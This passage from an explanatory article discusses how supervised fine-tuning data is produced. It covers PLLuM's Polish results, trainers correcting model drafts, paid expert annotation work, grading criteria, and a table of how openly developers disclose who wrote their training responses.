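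Pęzik and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on PLLuM's examples makes a model worse unless it has first learned enough Polish. Their table doesn't fully support this, because it has no results for the pretrained models before any fine-tuning. It does show that, without continued pretraining, models fine-tuned on PLLuM's examples scored lower than the developers' own fine-tuned versions in three of four cases.

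The scores also can't show how much the human writing helped, because every PLLuM model in the table learned from the same mixture of human-written, converted and model-written examples. A better test would take a model that had already gone through continued pretraining, then fine-tune one copy on human-written Polish responses and another on model-written responses to the same prompts. Polish readers would have to judge the results, because questions about history and grammar barely test whether an e-mail sounds natural.

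On Polish national exams, which test more general knowledge, PLLuM's models had no clear advantage. The 8-billion-parameter PLLuM model scored 47.68, compared with 47.41 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.42, compared with 67.13 for Meta's newer Llama 3.3.

Ma and colleagues found a similar limit in Japanese. They machine-translated their English prompts and had models write responses in Japanese. Models trained on these responses learned to follow instructions in Japanese but still lacked knowledge of Japanese culture. The PLLuM scores suggest that more Japanese text in pretraining would improve that knowledge more than different responses would.

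### Correcting a model's draft

A compromise is to have a trainer correct the model's response. PLLuM's trainers corrected responses in the early models' dialogues. When none of the responses they were choosing between for the preference data was acceptable, they wrote their own.

Correcting a model's draft is efficient because the loss is highest where the trainer disagrees with the model. Suppose a model drafts an e-mail of 120 tokens and a trainer replaces six of them. The model already gives the other 114 tokens a high probability, so their average loss might be 0.1, while the six new tokens average 3. The unchanged tokens then contribute 11.4 to the total loss and the corrections contribute 18. In this example, 5% of the tokens account for 61% of the loss, so training concentrates on the trainer's changes.

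When trainers edit a model's draft instead of writing from scratch, any mistake they overlook stays in the training example. If the draft came from another developer's model, the unchanged text will also teach some of that model's style. Every sentence in PLLuM's English-sounding e-mail is understandable, for example, so a hurried trainer might change only the commas.

The PLLuM test scores don't separate the effect of corrected dialogues from that of other examples. To measure the value of corrections, a developer could compare three sets of responses to the same prompts: the model's drafts, the corrected drafts, and responses that trainers wrote without seeing a draft. The developer would also need to compare the trainers' time, because writing everything by hand might take several times as long as correcting drafts for only a modest gain.

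### What developers hire people to do

Recent job advertisements cover much more than writing answers. According to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, AI companies are seeking doctors, litigators, air traffic controllers, musicians and improvising actors, among others. Mercor says its training jobs pay an average of $105 an hour.

Much of this work is judging what models write. A Hollywood screenwriter told CBS News that she spends 30 hours a week on creative writing for chatbots, checking structure, characters and clumsy transitions much as she would with a student. Mercor advertised $50 an hour for generalists to look for errors in AI search results. A listing for psychiatry experts offered up to $350 an hour to invent clinical scenarios and evaluate models' responses against evidence-based standards.

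A scenario written by a psychiatrist could work as a demonstration if the psychiatrist also wrote the ideal response. It could also become a reinforcement learning task, with the psychiatrist setting the standards for judging the model's attempts.

Grading criteria can be better value than demonstrations when an expert's time is this expensive. A demonstration shows one good response to one prompt, while a set of criteria can be used to score any number of responses from any version of the model. For *HSS-Synth*, experts wrote 12 criteria covering qualities such as coherence, depth of knowledge and emotional expression. A model used them to select web documents for a dataset of 237,000 examples. When the researchers checked its ratings on more than 400 texts, they matched the majority view of human raters 86% of the time.

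That also means the model's judgment differed from the majority of raters' on about one text in seven. If these differences follow a pattern, such as higher ratings for ornate prose, they will affect the whole dataset. So developers who use criteria this way still need people to check how the model applies them.

These examples suggest a rough division of work in which people supply prompts and scenarios, decide what counts as a good answer and check difficult cases, while models write most of the text. Human-written responses remain useful where models have recognisable weaknesses, as with Polish e-mails. But advertisements describe what companies want to buy, so they don't show how much human-written text ends up in the training data.

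### What developers disclose

Developers rarely publish enough to show who wrote their models' training responses. Pęzik and colleagues reviewed the documents for a number of models whose weights are public. Their findings run to early 2025, so they don't cover the newest models:

| Model | What the documents say about the responses | Data published? |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People wrote them, following published guidelines | Yes |
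| OLMo | They come from a list of named datasets, including No Robots | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | They combine "human-annotated" and synthetic data | No |
| Gemma | An unnamed model answered human-written and model-written prompts, and Google added other data | No |
| Nemotron | Models wrote much of the data in a documented process | Only the starting data |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Other DeepSeek models wrote them | No |
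| Phi | Models wrote them, with few details | No |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nothing | No |
| Falcon 3 | Nothing | No |

Meta was more specific about Llama 2. It gave the number of demonstrations, explained that trainers from outside vendors wrote them, and said that it had not used data from Meta's users. It did not release the examples.

Less information is available from workers. CBS News reports that job advertisements usually don't name the AI developer and that trainers must sign non-disclosure agreements, so trainers may be unable to say how many responses they write from scratch.

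Even a developer's statement can be hard to interpret. "Human-annotated" might mean that a person wrote the response, corrected a model's draft or just marked it as acceptable. These take very different amounts of work, but SFT treats the resulting text the same way. A developer could make its claims much clearer by reporting how many responses were produced each way and how many nobody read before training.
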